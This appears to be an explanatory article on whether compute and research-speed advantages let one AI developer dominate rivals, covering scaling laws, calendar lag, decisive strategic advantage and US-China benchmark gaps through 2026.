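# Whether compute and research-speed leads decide outcomes of competition between AI developers

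## What would it mean for a lead to decide the outcome?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). They compete for customers, researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. Politicians in the United States often describe this competition as a race against China. Some people argue that a developer with far more computing power than its rivals, and with AI that speeds up its own research, will leave smaller projects behind, whether or not anyone's AI does what its makers want. Others think that followers catch up, or that being ahead in AI gives less power than it seems to.

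The argument goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what the first project to build such a machine could do to everyone else. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea's recent spread into policy largely to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States and China would race for exclusive control of such machines.

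### Compute, calendar lag and capability gap

Compute means the computing power available to a developer, which comes from AI chips it owns or rents in data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts the uses of these chips into research, training and inference. Training produces a model, and inference means running a finished model, mostly for customers. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference and the rest for research and training, so a developer's total compute overstates what it can put into making its next model.

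Before the training run that produces a named model, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tests competing ideas, and trains whole models that it never releases (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

Comparisons between developers usually start from the compute ratio, which is how many times as much compute one has as the other. This ratio leaves out how efficient each developer's algorithms are. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with fewer operations, so researchers also use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with a third of its rival's chips but algorithms three times as efficient has the same effective compute as its rival.

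All of these measure inputs. A lead can also be measured by output, meaning how capable each developer's AI is. The leader is the developer with the most capable AI, and any developer behind it is a follower. Calendar lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level of capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best model is than the follower's at a given moment. If AI progress speeds up enough, the capability gap can widen even as a follower halves its calendar lag.

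Putting a number on a capability gap requires a common scale. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI merges scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single figure. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. A statistical procedure estimates a capability C for every model, and for every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, so that

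expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The same gain in ECI points raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. On two benchmarks of equal difficulty, a rise from 140 to 150 takes the expected score from 25% to 72% if scores climb steeply with capability, but only from 39% to 59% if they climb more gradually. No particular lead in ECI points corresponds to cornering a market or winning a war.

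The index allows a rough conversion between calendar lag and capability gap. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer six months behind has a gap of about 7 points. At four times that pace, the gap would be about 28 points.

### Three things a lead might decide

Winning the AI race can mean different things. A developer may have the best model at some moment. It may keep the best model through several generations while others try to catch up. Or it may gain enough power to stop the others' research or, in the extreme, to dictate terms to governments. A company that releases the best model in March and is overtaken in June has won only in the first sense, while the argument that leads decide outcomes is mostly about the other two.

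*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that a developer that had the best models early may keep its commercial position after losing its performance advantage, because of network effects and economies of scale.

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, starts from his definition, which is superiority in technology and other respects great enough for "complete world domination". That bar is very high and hard to test for. Pimpale proposes a working version, in which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues developing. Bostrom kept the power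 to dominate separate from the willingness to use it. If willingness counts, a weapon that is decisive for a terrorist group can be useless to a democracy that would never fire it.

Evidence that a lead lets a company win markets is weak evidence that it would let the company control the world, because a company can have a good deal of power over its competitors without coming close to that.

### The argument in five premises

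An AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its developers or users intend. This definition follows Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) and covers only motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples because they wrongly believe their employer likes apples is aligned but mistaken. Because an AI can also be extremely able and not aligned at all, it makes sense to ask whether ability alone decides who wins.

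The argument that it does, given enough compute, runs as follows:

1. More compute gives better models.
2. Better models speed up research, including research on AI.
3. The resulting lead lasts.
4. A lasting lead gives power over rivals.
5. None of this depends on whether the AI is aligned.

If more compute gives better models, the developer with the most compute should have the best model, other things being equal. The main reason to expect its lead to last is faster research. To have power over its rivals, the developer must not only be ahead but also be able to make them do things.

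Ajeya Cotra describes most of this chain on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra argues that when AI enormously accelerates AI research, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability, so a company a few months ahead at the right moment could soon have AI vastly more powerful than all its competitors' systems. Police and armies might then depend on that one company for their defence, or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra thinks the situation would be extremely precarious even if misalignment were not an issue. The forecast depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it does the research.

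It is also a forecast, not a recommendation, so someone could accept all five premises and still oppose a race. Mateusz separates the claim that some AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from three others often conflated with it: that the United States could build such an AI soon, that American dominance would be good, and that racing is the best policy even after rivals react.

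### Where the objections fall

More compute may stop producing meaningfully better models if performance nears a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and that further progress on that task hardly matters. As a leader nears such a ceiling, smaller developers narrow the gap. But some contests have no fixed ceiling, because success depends on being better than the opponent. In trading or litigation, a small advantage may bring a disproportionately large reward.

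Doubts about faster research mostly concern how strong the feedback would be when AI improves AI. Nobody knows under what conditions this process would become self-sustaining or where it would stop, and Mateusz concludes that it is a poor foundation for a national strategy. People who expect a strong effect answer that a developer can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, each thinking faster than a person, so reaching human level in AI research would bring an unusually large gain.

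A lead may not last, because technology spreads. Denain and Wu observe that a follower could skip much of the expensive experimentation by learning from the leader which ideas work. The essayist Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that whoever is behind can usually steal the technology and catch up. Pilz and colleagues accept that capabilities spread but still expect the largest investors to stay ahead. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer invests in training compute and f converts that money into performance. Cheaper chips and better algorithms improve f every year. More developers can then afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest investor can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). If everyone has the same f, whoever has the largest i is ahead at every date. This conclusion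 depends heavily on f being the same for everyone, but a follower can have a better f because its algorithms are better, and a leader can have one because it keeps its discoveries secret.

Critics who doubt that a lead would turn into power have the most varied arguments. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and, in Mateusz's judgement, failed abjectly. Pimpale collects other objections: new weapons require energy and physical experiments as well as intelligence, the victim of an attack may still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and rivals who see the danger coming may sabotage the leading project first. Strong AI systems may also have flaws that a weaker opponent can exploit, such as vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model fail where it normally succeeds. The best reply to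 all these objections relies on speed and surprise. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject hosted by Katja Grace (2014), Christiano agreed with Bostrom that there are several reasons to expect a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved very abruptly, especially if the change surprised most of the world. Without such rapid changes, Christiano saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

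Alignment raises two objections to the argument that compute decides the outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also imply a heightened risk of losing control of it. If an AI is powerful enough to defeat a rival state, its owners have reason to fear it too, and the developer with the most compute could build the AI that prevails but lose control of it. The second objection is that making an AI aligned may take extra compute or time, or reduce its capability, and this "alignment tax" could let a careless follower overtake a careful leader. A defender of the argument can answer the first objection by claiming only that compute decides whose AI prevails, while alignment decides whether its owner benefits. Answering the second requires quantitative evidence that the tax is small compared with the leader's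 advantage.

### An example with ten times the compute

Suppose developer A has a million chips and developer B has 100,000, and both use the same share of them for research and training. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year at both companies, through more chips and better algorithms, and that it alone determines how capable a model is. B then reaches every level of capability exactly one year after A. If capability rises by 14 ECI points a year, the gap between them is 14 points.

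A wins the contest for the best model on the first day and keeps winning it for as long as both companies grow at the same rate, because the ratio between them stays tenfold.

Now let A try to use its AI to shut down B's research for good. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, work out when the first powerful AI could permanently disable a later one. In their simplest model the attack succeeds only if

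attack time < lag + defence time.

Attack time is how long the leader's AI needs to plan and carry out an attack. Defence time is how long the follower's AI needs to put up a defence once it reaches the capability the leader's AI had when it started planning. Suppose A leads B by 12 months, and A's attack time is 18 months because factories have to build the weapons its AI designs. If B's defence time is three months, its defence is ready after 12 + 3 = 15 months, three months before the attack. A then has no power over B, even though it had the better model throughout.

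B might even be stronger in a fight if it spent its year on drones while A spent it on chat subscriptions. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander describes a country that loses to its rival because its smarter AI sits in a data centre answering questions, while the rival's weaker AI already runs robots, drones and missile targeting. He adds that such an advantage would look much less impressive if one side's models became superintelligent while the other side's were still approaching that level.

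Faster research helps A only if it shortens the attack time by more than the other two times. If AI halved all three, the attack would take 9 months and B's defence would be ready after 7.5, so B would still be safe. If the attack took 10 months and B's lag stayed at 12, A would strike before B had a comparable AI. But if B had learned enough from A's published work to cut its lag to 6 months, its defence would be ready after 9 months, before A's attack.

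## What does more compute buy an AI developer?

In the example of developers A and B, a model's capability depended only on effective compute. Researchers have found roughly similar relationships, called scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from the compute used to train it.

### Loss falls more slowly as compute grows

A language model gets much of its ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token in a test text, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, remove the minus sign, and average the results. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

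Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this scaling law:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The loss cannot fall below 1.7, because even a perfect model could not predict exactly what a person will write next. Compute can reduce only the part of the loss above 1.7, called the reducible loss.

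| Operations in training | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.416 | 2.116 | |
| 10^23 | 0.291 | 1.991 | 0.125 |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss. The last step in the table takes a thousand times as many operations as the first but reduces the loss by only about a third as much. Halving the reducible loss takes almost 90 times the compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, though not for GPT-5. By this formula, each hundredfold increase would have roughly halved the reducible loss.

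After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and a program strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining.

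The same seems to hold for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight models that reason before answering, ECI scores at a fixed pretraining loss have risen about half as fast as the best open-weight scores. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a developer with more compute can do more of it. But two developers with the same effective compute for pretraining can end up with very different models.

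### Most research compute goes into experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public. These estimates have wide error margins, but they imply that OpenAI outspent MiniMax by about 15 to 1 on final training runs and by about 40 to 1 on other research and training compute. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the gap in the amount of computation performed may differ from the gap in spending.

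Experiments take a lot of compute partly because a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes. A developer with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas in models of the same size, or the same number in training runs ten times as large. It probably won't make ten times as many discoveries, since its researchers presumably try the most promising ideas first.

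Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that developers with more compute are more likely to find new algorithms first. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models based on the Transformer (the standard design for such models), as well as scaling laws and reasoning models. Rich developers can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Still, being short of compute can make researchers inventive. The essay credits DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with important efficiency improvements, and suggests that a small developer may be more willing to try a risky method because it loses less if a training run fails.

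### Cheaper training helps every developer

Developers with little compute also benefit from cheaper chips and from discoveries that spread. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, and that about every nine months better algorithms halved the compute needed to recognise images with a given accuracy. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

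Other developers can eventually afford to match the largest investor's results (the access effect), but by then the largest investor has achieved better ones (the performance effect). The first developer to reach a new capability may have a monopoly on it until a second developer reaches it. That monopoly matters most when a small improvement makes a product usable, as when language models became coherent enough to power chatbots.

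The largest budgets have also grown fastest. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this information about GPT-4.

Performance ceilings let followers catch up. A ceiling can be technical, when a model has already extracted everything useful from its data, or practical, when better performance wouldn't make the product more useful. For example, better recognition of rare words doesn't improve a voice-controlled device that recognises only a fixed set of commands.

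If model capabilities reach a ceiling and rivals catch up, a leader may still keep its customers. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, and people who rely on these products may not switch to an equally good rival. A leader can also use exclusionary tactics against smaller competitors. And a developer with more compute can still run more copies of its model or run them faster.

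### How far behind is a developer with a tenth of the compute?

If both developers use the same algorithms and the compute ratio stays constant, a short calculation gives the follower's calendar lag. Let E be the leader's effective compute today, let G be the factor by which both developers' effective compute grows each year, and let k be the compute ratio. The follower has E/k today and will have (E/k) × G^d after d years. It reaches the leader's present level when

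(E/k) × G^d = E, so G^d = k and d = ln k / ln G.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume, OpenAI's compute grows about 4.2-fold. They also assume that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two gives G ≈ 11.8, provided the share of compute that goes into training stays the same. For k = 10, the lag is

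d = ln 10 / ln 11.8 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

A developer's lead grows only with the logarithm of its compute advantage. A threefold advantage gives a lead of just over five months, a tenfold advantage gives 11 months, and a hundredfold advantage gives 22 months. If capabilities improve by 14 ECI points a year, an 11-month lead corresponds to a gap of about 13 points.

Growth may recently have become much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Under a scaling law with a fixed exponent, if loss falls seven times as fast from the same starting level, ln G is seven times as large, which would make the lag one seventh as long.

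Dividing 11 months by seven would be a mistake, however, because the earlier rate was unusually low. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and suggests that it then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the rate since early 2026 partly reflects catching up and may not last. A smaller acceleration would still shorten the lag noticeably. If algorithmic efficiency were growing eightfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be about eight months behind.

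Faster growth would not necessarily bring the follower closer in capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that general capability, estimated from many benchmarks, rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If that holds, a tenfold compute ratio produces the same capability gap whether the two developers are improving quickly or slowly. With faster growth, the follower reaches the leader's current capability sooner, but by then the leader has moved ahead by the same amount.

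The formula is naive because it assumes a constant ratio and shared algorithms. A follower can shorten its lag by copying the leader or training on the leader's outputs, but the lag can grow if the leader keeps its discoveries secret.

### Some algorithms work best in large training runs

Two developers can know the same algorithms and still benefit unequally. An algorithm is scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A new design makes a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If the efficiency gain grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, that factor would be about 1.3. A developer with ten times as much compute as a rival using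 the same design would then have about 13 times as much effective compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect in the history of language models. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, singly and together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding rough estimates for untested improvements still gave less than a hundredfold gain.

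They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. At a loss that small models could reach, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and at the compute levels of 2017 they estimate it would have needed about 77 times as much. Most other changes helped large and small models about equally. Extending the trends to the largest training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

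If this is right, published estimates of algorithmic progress describe what the largest developers gained, smaller ones gained much less, and the naive lag is too short. In the extreme case where all algorithmic gains come from running known algorithms at larger scale, a follower advances only as fast as its own compute grows. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 19 months behind instead of 11. It would also have trouble discovering algorithms that work best at scale, because an algorithm that greatly improves large models may do little for small ones or even make them worse.

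The largest model in these experiments, though, had only 29 million parameters, and the paper extrapolates the trends to training runs hundreds of thousands of times as large or more. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the measured difference in scaling. When the paper varied that difference by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

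### Will the models converge anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns will eventually leave even a huge compute lead with almost no value. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms increase the meek developer's effective compute 3.9-fold a year. The leader benefits from the same improvements and also increases its spending, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

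If the two developers start level, the leader pulls ahead for a little over three years, until its loss is 0.20 lower. Then the difference shrinks. After ten years the leader is using over 300,000 times as much compute, but its loss is only 0.09 lower. After 20 years the difference is about 0.01. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, the difference starts shrinking after about ten years instead of three.

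The difference in loss shrinks, but the meek developer falls further behind in time. It takes 9.7 years to reach the loss the leader reached after five, and more than 19 to reach the loss the leader reached after ten. If the leader instead always has ten times the follower's compute, the time lag stays constant and the follower's reducible loss stays 43% higher than the leader's, so the absolute difference shrinks as both losses fall. Whether the leader still has a meaningful advantage depends on how much small differences in loss matter.

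One test is how much text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts it better. The formula in *Meek Models* gives about 13 tokens for a difference of 0.20 and about 265 for a difference of 0.01, with a 5% chance of error. *Meek Models* presents this increase as evidence that the models become indistinguishable. But 265 tokens is less than a page of text, and a model may write millions of pages.

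A model can also gain an important skill with little change in its average loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that only a few tokens in ordinary text involve elementary mathematics, but that predicting them requires the rules of arithmetic. If one token in a thousand depends on some skill, and learning it raises the model's probability of getting that token right from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.002.

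At OpenAI, a small drop in loss came with a large gain in capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test set, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved in the meantime, so the lower loss does not explain all of the gain. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the scaling law above because they come from a different test set.

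In 2026, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson joined Fogelson and Brown in qualifying the argument. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap between rich and poor developers always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising only from 3.8 to 4.5 as compute increases from 10^20 to 10^40 operations.

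Both kinds of measure can apply to the same ability. One software engineer might check an AI's work every few hours and want as few mistakes as possible in each stretch, so once the cheap model is right almost every time, the expensive one adds little. Another might want to hand over the longest possible project. If every step has to succeed, a model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a project of about 69 steps. Lowering the error rate by half a percentage point, to 0.5%, doubles that length to about 139 steps.

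If mistakes fall at the same rate as reducible loss, ten times the compute cuts them by 30% and lengthens the projects a model can complete by about 43%. That advantage would last as long as the compute ratio did, but it would not be overwhelming, because a customer might well prefer a cheaper model that handles projects about two thirds as long.

A small advantage can be worth much more in direct competition. A government contract may go to whichever model scores highest, however narrow the margin. In board games such as Hex, researchers have found that playing strength rises as a power of compute, so a player with a fixed multiple of its opponent's compute wins the same share of games however good both become, unless they approach perfect play. But any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program gives no further advantage against people. The same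 may be true of some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a small developer's model can do that reliably, a larger developer's better model matters little.

Even where models converge, the gap usually widens before it narrows. A leader's advantage could therefore be greatest in the years when the leader has the most opportunity to use it.

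## How far ahead are the developers with the most compute?

The largest American developers have roughly ten times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones, and by most measurements the best American models are four to nine months ahead. Within each country, however, the developer with the most chips has often not had the best model.

### Who has how much compute

Developers seldom publish how many chips they use, so outsiders have to estimate. In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Pilz and Khan (2026) project that the top five American developers have ten times as much compute on average as the top five Chinese ones, with an 80% chance that the true ratio lies between 6 and 18. In their projection, OpenAI and Anthropic each have the equivalent of about 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 AI chips, Seed (the AI division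 of ByteDance, TikTok's creator) has 350,000, and DeepSeek has 35,000.

By these figures, OpenAI has about five times as much compute as Seed and about 50 times as much as DeepSeek. The tenfold gap between Seed and DeepSeek, both Chinese developers, is as large as the gap between the average American developer and the average Chinese one.

Pilz and Khan argue for controls on chip exports to China, and their case is stronger if compute matters a lot. But writers with other aims use similar ratios. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1 and concludes that this lead is probably large enough for the United States to slow down. Dan Wang puts it at about 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack and Wang both compare whole countries, and all three estimates may rest partly on the same chip data, so their agreement is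 weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

Spending gives a rough check. According to the think tank Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, which averages about $163 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. But much of this money pays for data centres that other companies rent, so these figures don't show how much compute each company's own AI researchers get.

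The ratio also depends on how many projects share the chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the average American developer has ten times as much compute as the average Chinese one, five Chinese developers working together would have half as much as one American developer. The naive formula for calendar lag would then give just over three months instead of 11. Pooling would be hard because the chips sit in different data centres and the companies need many of them to serve customers. So far, Chinese companies have trained separate models.

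### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure a developer's lag in calendar time by taking its model's score on a test and finding when a leading developer first released a model that scored at least as well. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in that period came from the United States.

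Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, puts the average lag on the ECI at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag was longer in its tests of particular skills, at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months for cyber skills.

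Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, adds that on 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed most like a Claude model that Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network.

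| Test | Date | Follower | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | average since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| ECI | October 2025 | open-weight models | 3 | Epoch AI |
| ECI | May 2026 | open-weight models | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills | July 2026 | open-weight models | 4–7 | AISI |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | open-weight models | about 7 | Epoch AI |
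| Cyber skills | October 2026 | open-weight models | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

In November 2026, Wang estimated that Chinese developers were six to nine months behind, which is at the upper end of this range. Ahmed (2026) reported the same month, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months as American restrictions tighten.

### Why months and points can disagree

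Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lag the leaders by four months and by an average of 8 ECI points. These figures seem to conflict, because at 14 points a year the leaders would need about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The figures differ because the lag in months depends on when the leaders passed the follower's score, while the gap in points depends on how far they have advanced since. On 20 April 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on the ECI. Google had passed that score five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scores 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The gap grew to 7.8 points, but Kimi K2.6 was still about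 five months behind.

Measurement error also makes the lag uncertain. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.6's capability at between 148.4 and 159.3. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, OpenAI would have passed it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the lag would be more than eight months. At the top, Kimi K2.6 would be level with GPT-5.5 Pro. Averaging over several models reduces this error, but a one-month difference between two published lags may not be real.

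These lags all measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. People who ask how far behind China is often want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two lags are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader improves faster.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of test

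On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and many people asked whether China had caught up. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford study from earlier that year, which concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By Moonshot's own count, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12.

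In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Kimi K3 lagged behind the US frontier on two indexes. It was about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index. On the ECI, it was a little over five months behind, based on a preliminary estimate of 155.5 points (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2). Tests of AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The ECI takes more account of how hard each benchmark is, and Kimi K3 did much worse on hard mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

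Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. On that evidence, Moonshot made ordinary progress, and its model looked exceptional because the popular tests suited it. The lag in months can also be longer than the gap in points suggests. Kimi K3 scored about 4.5 points below Fable 5, which is less than four months of progress at the usual pace, but it lagged by more than five months.

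Its forward-looking lag was longer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161 ECI points. The trend for all Chinese models reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months later, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai both reach it in late December 2026, after nearly nine months. Even without counting Mythos Preview, Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. These forecasts extend trends based on few models, so one unusually good or bad release could change them by months.

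Kimi K3 was further behind in cyber skills. In joint tests by the British institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) nevertheless places it above GLM-5.2, which was 4.3 months behind on AISI's narrow tests. A wide gap in scores can therefore reflect a lag of only a few months if the leaders have recently improved quickly.

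In October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it matched an American model's level on the Progress Index within 93 days. Yet by early December the top closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of it on the Intelligence Index. Because both sides release models every few months, the gap looks smaller just after a Chinese release and larger just before one.

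### Private tests usually show longer lags

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so they may end up in a model's training data by accident. A developer may also train on similar questions and keep whichever version of its model scores best. Both raise the score without an equal gain in general ability. This is harder with a private benchmark, because the testers keep the questions secret.

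Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were about four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public tests than their closed rivals do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) also used several of CAISI's own tests. enraged_camel's headline for the result, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, is in line with the longer estimate.

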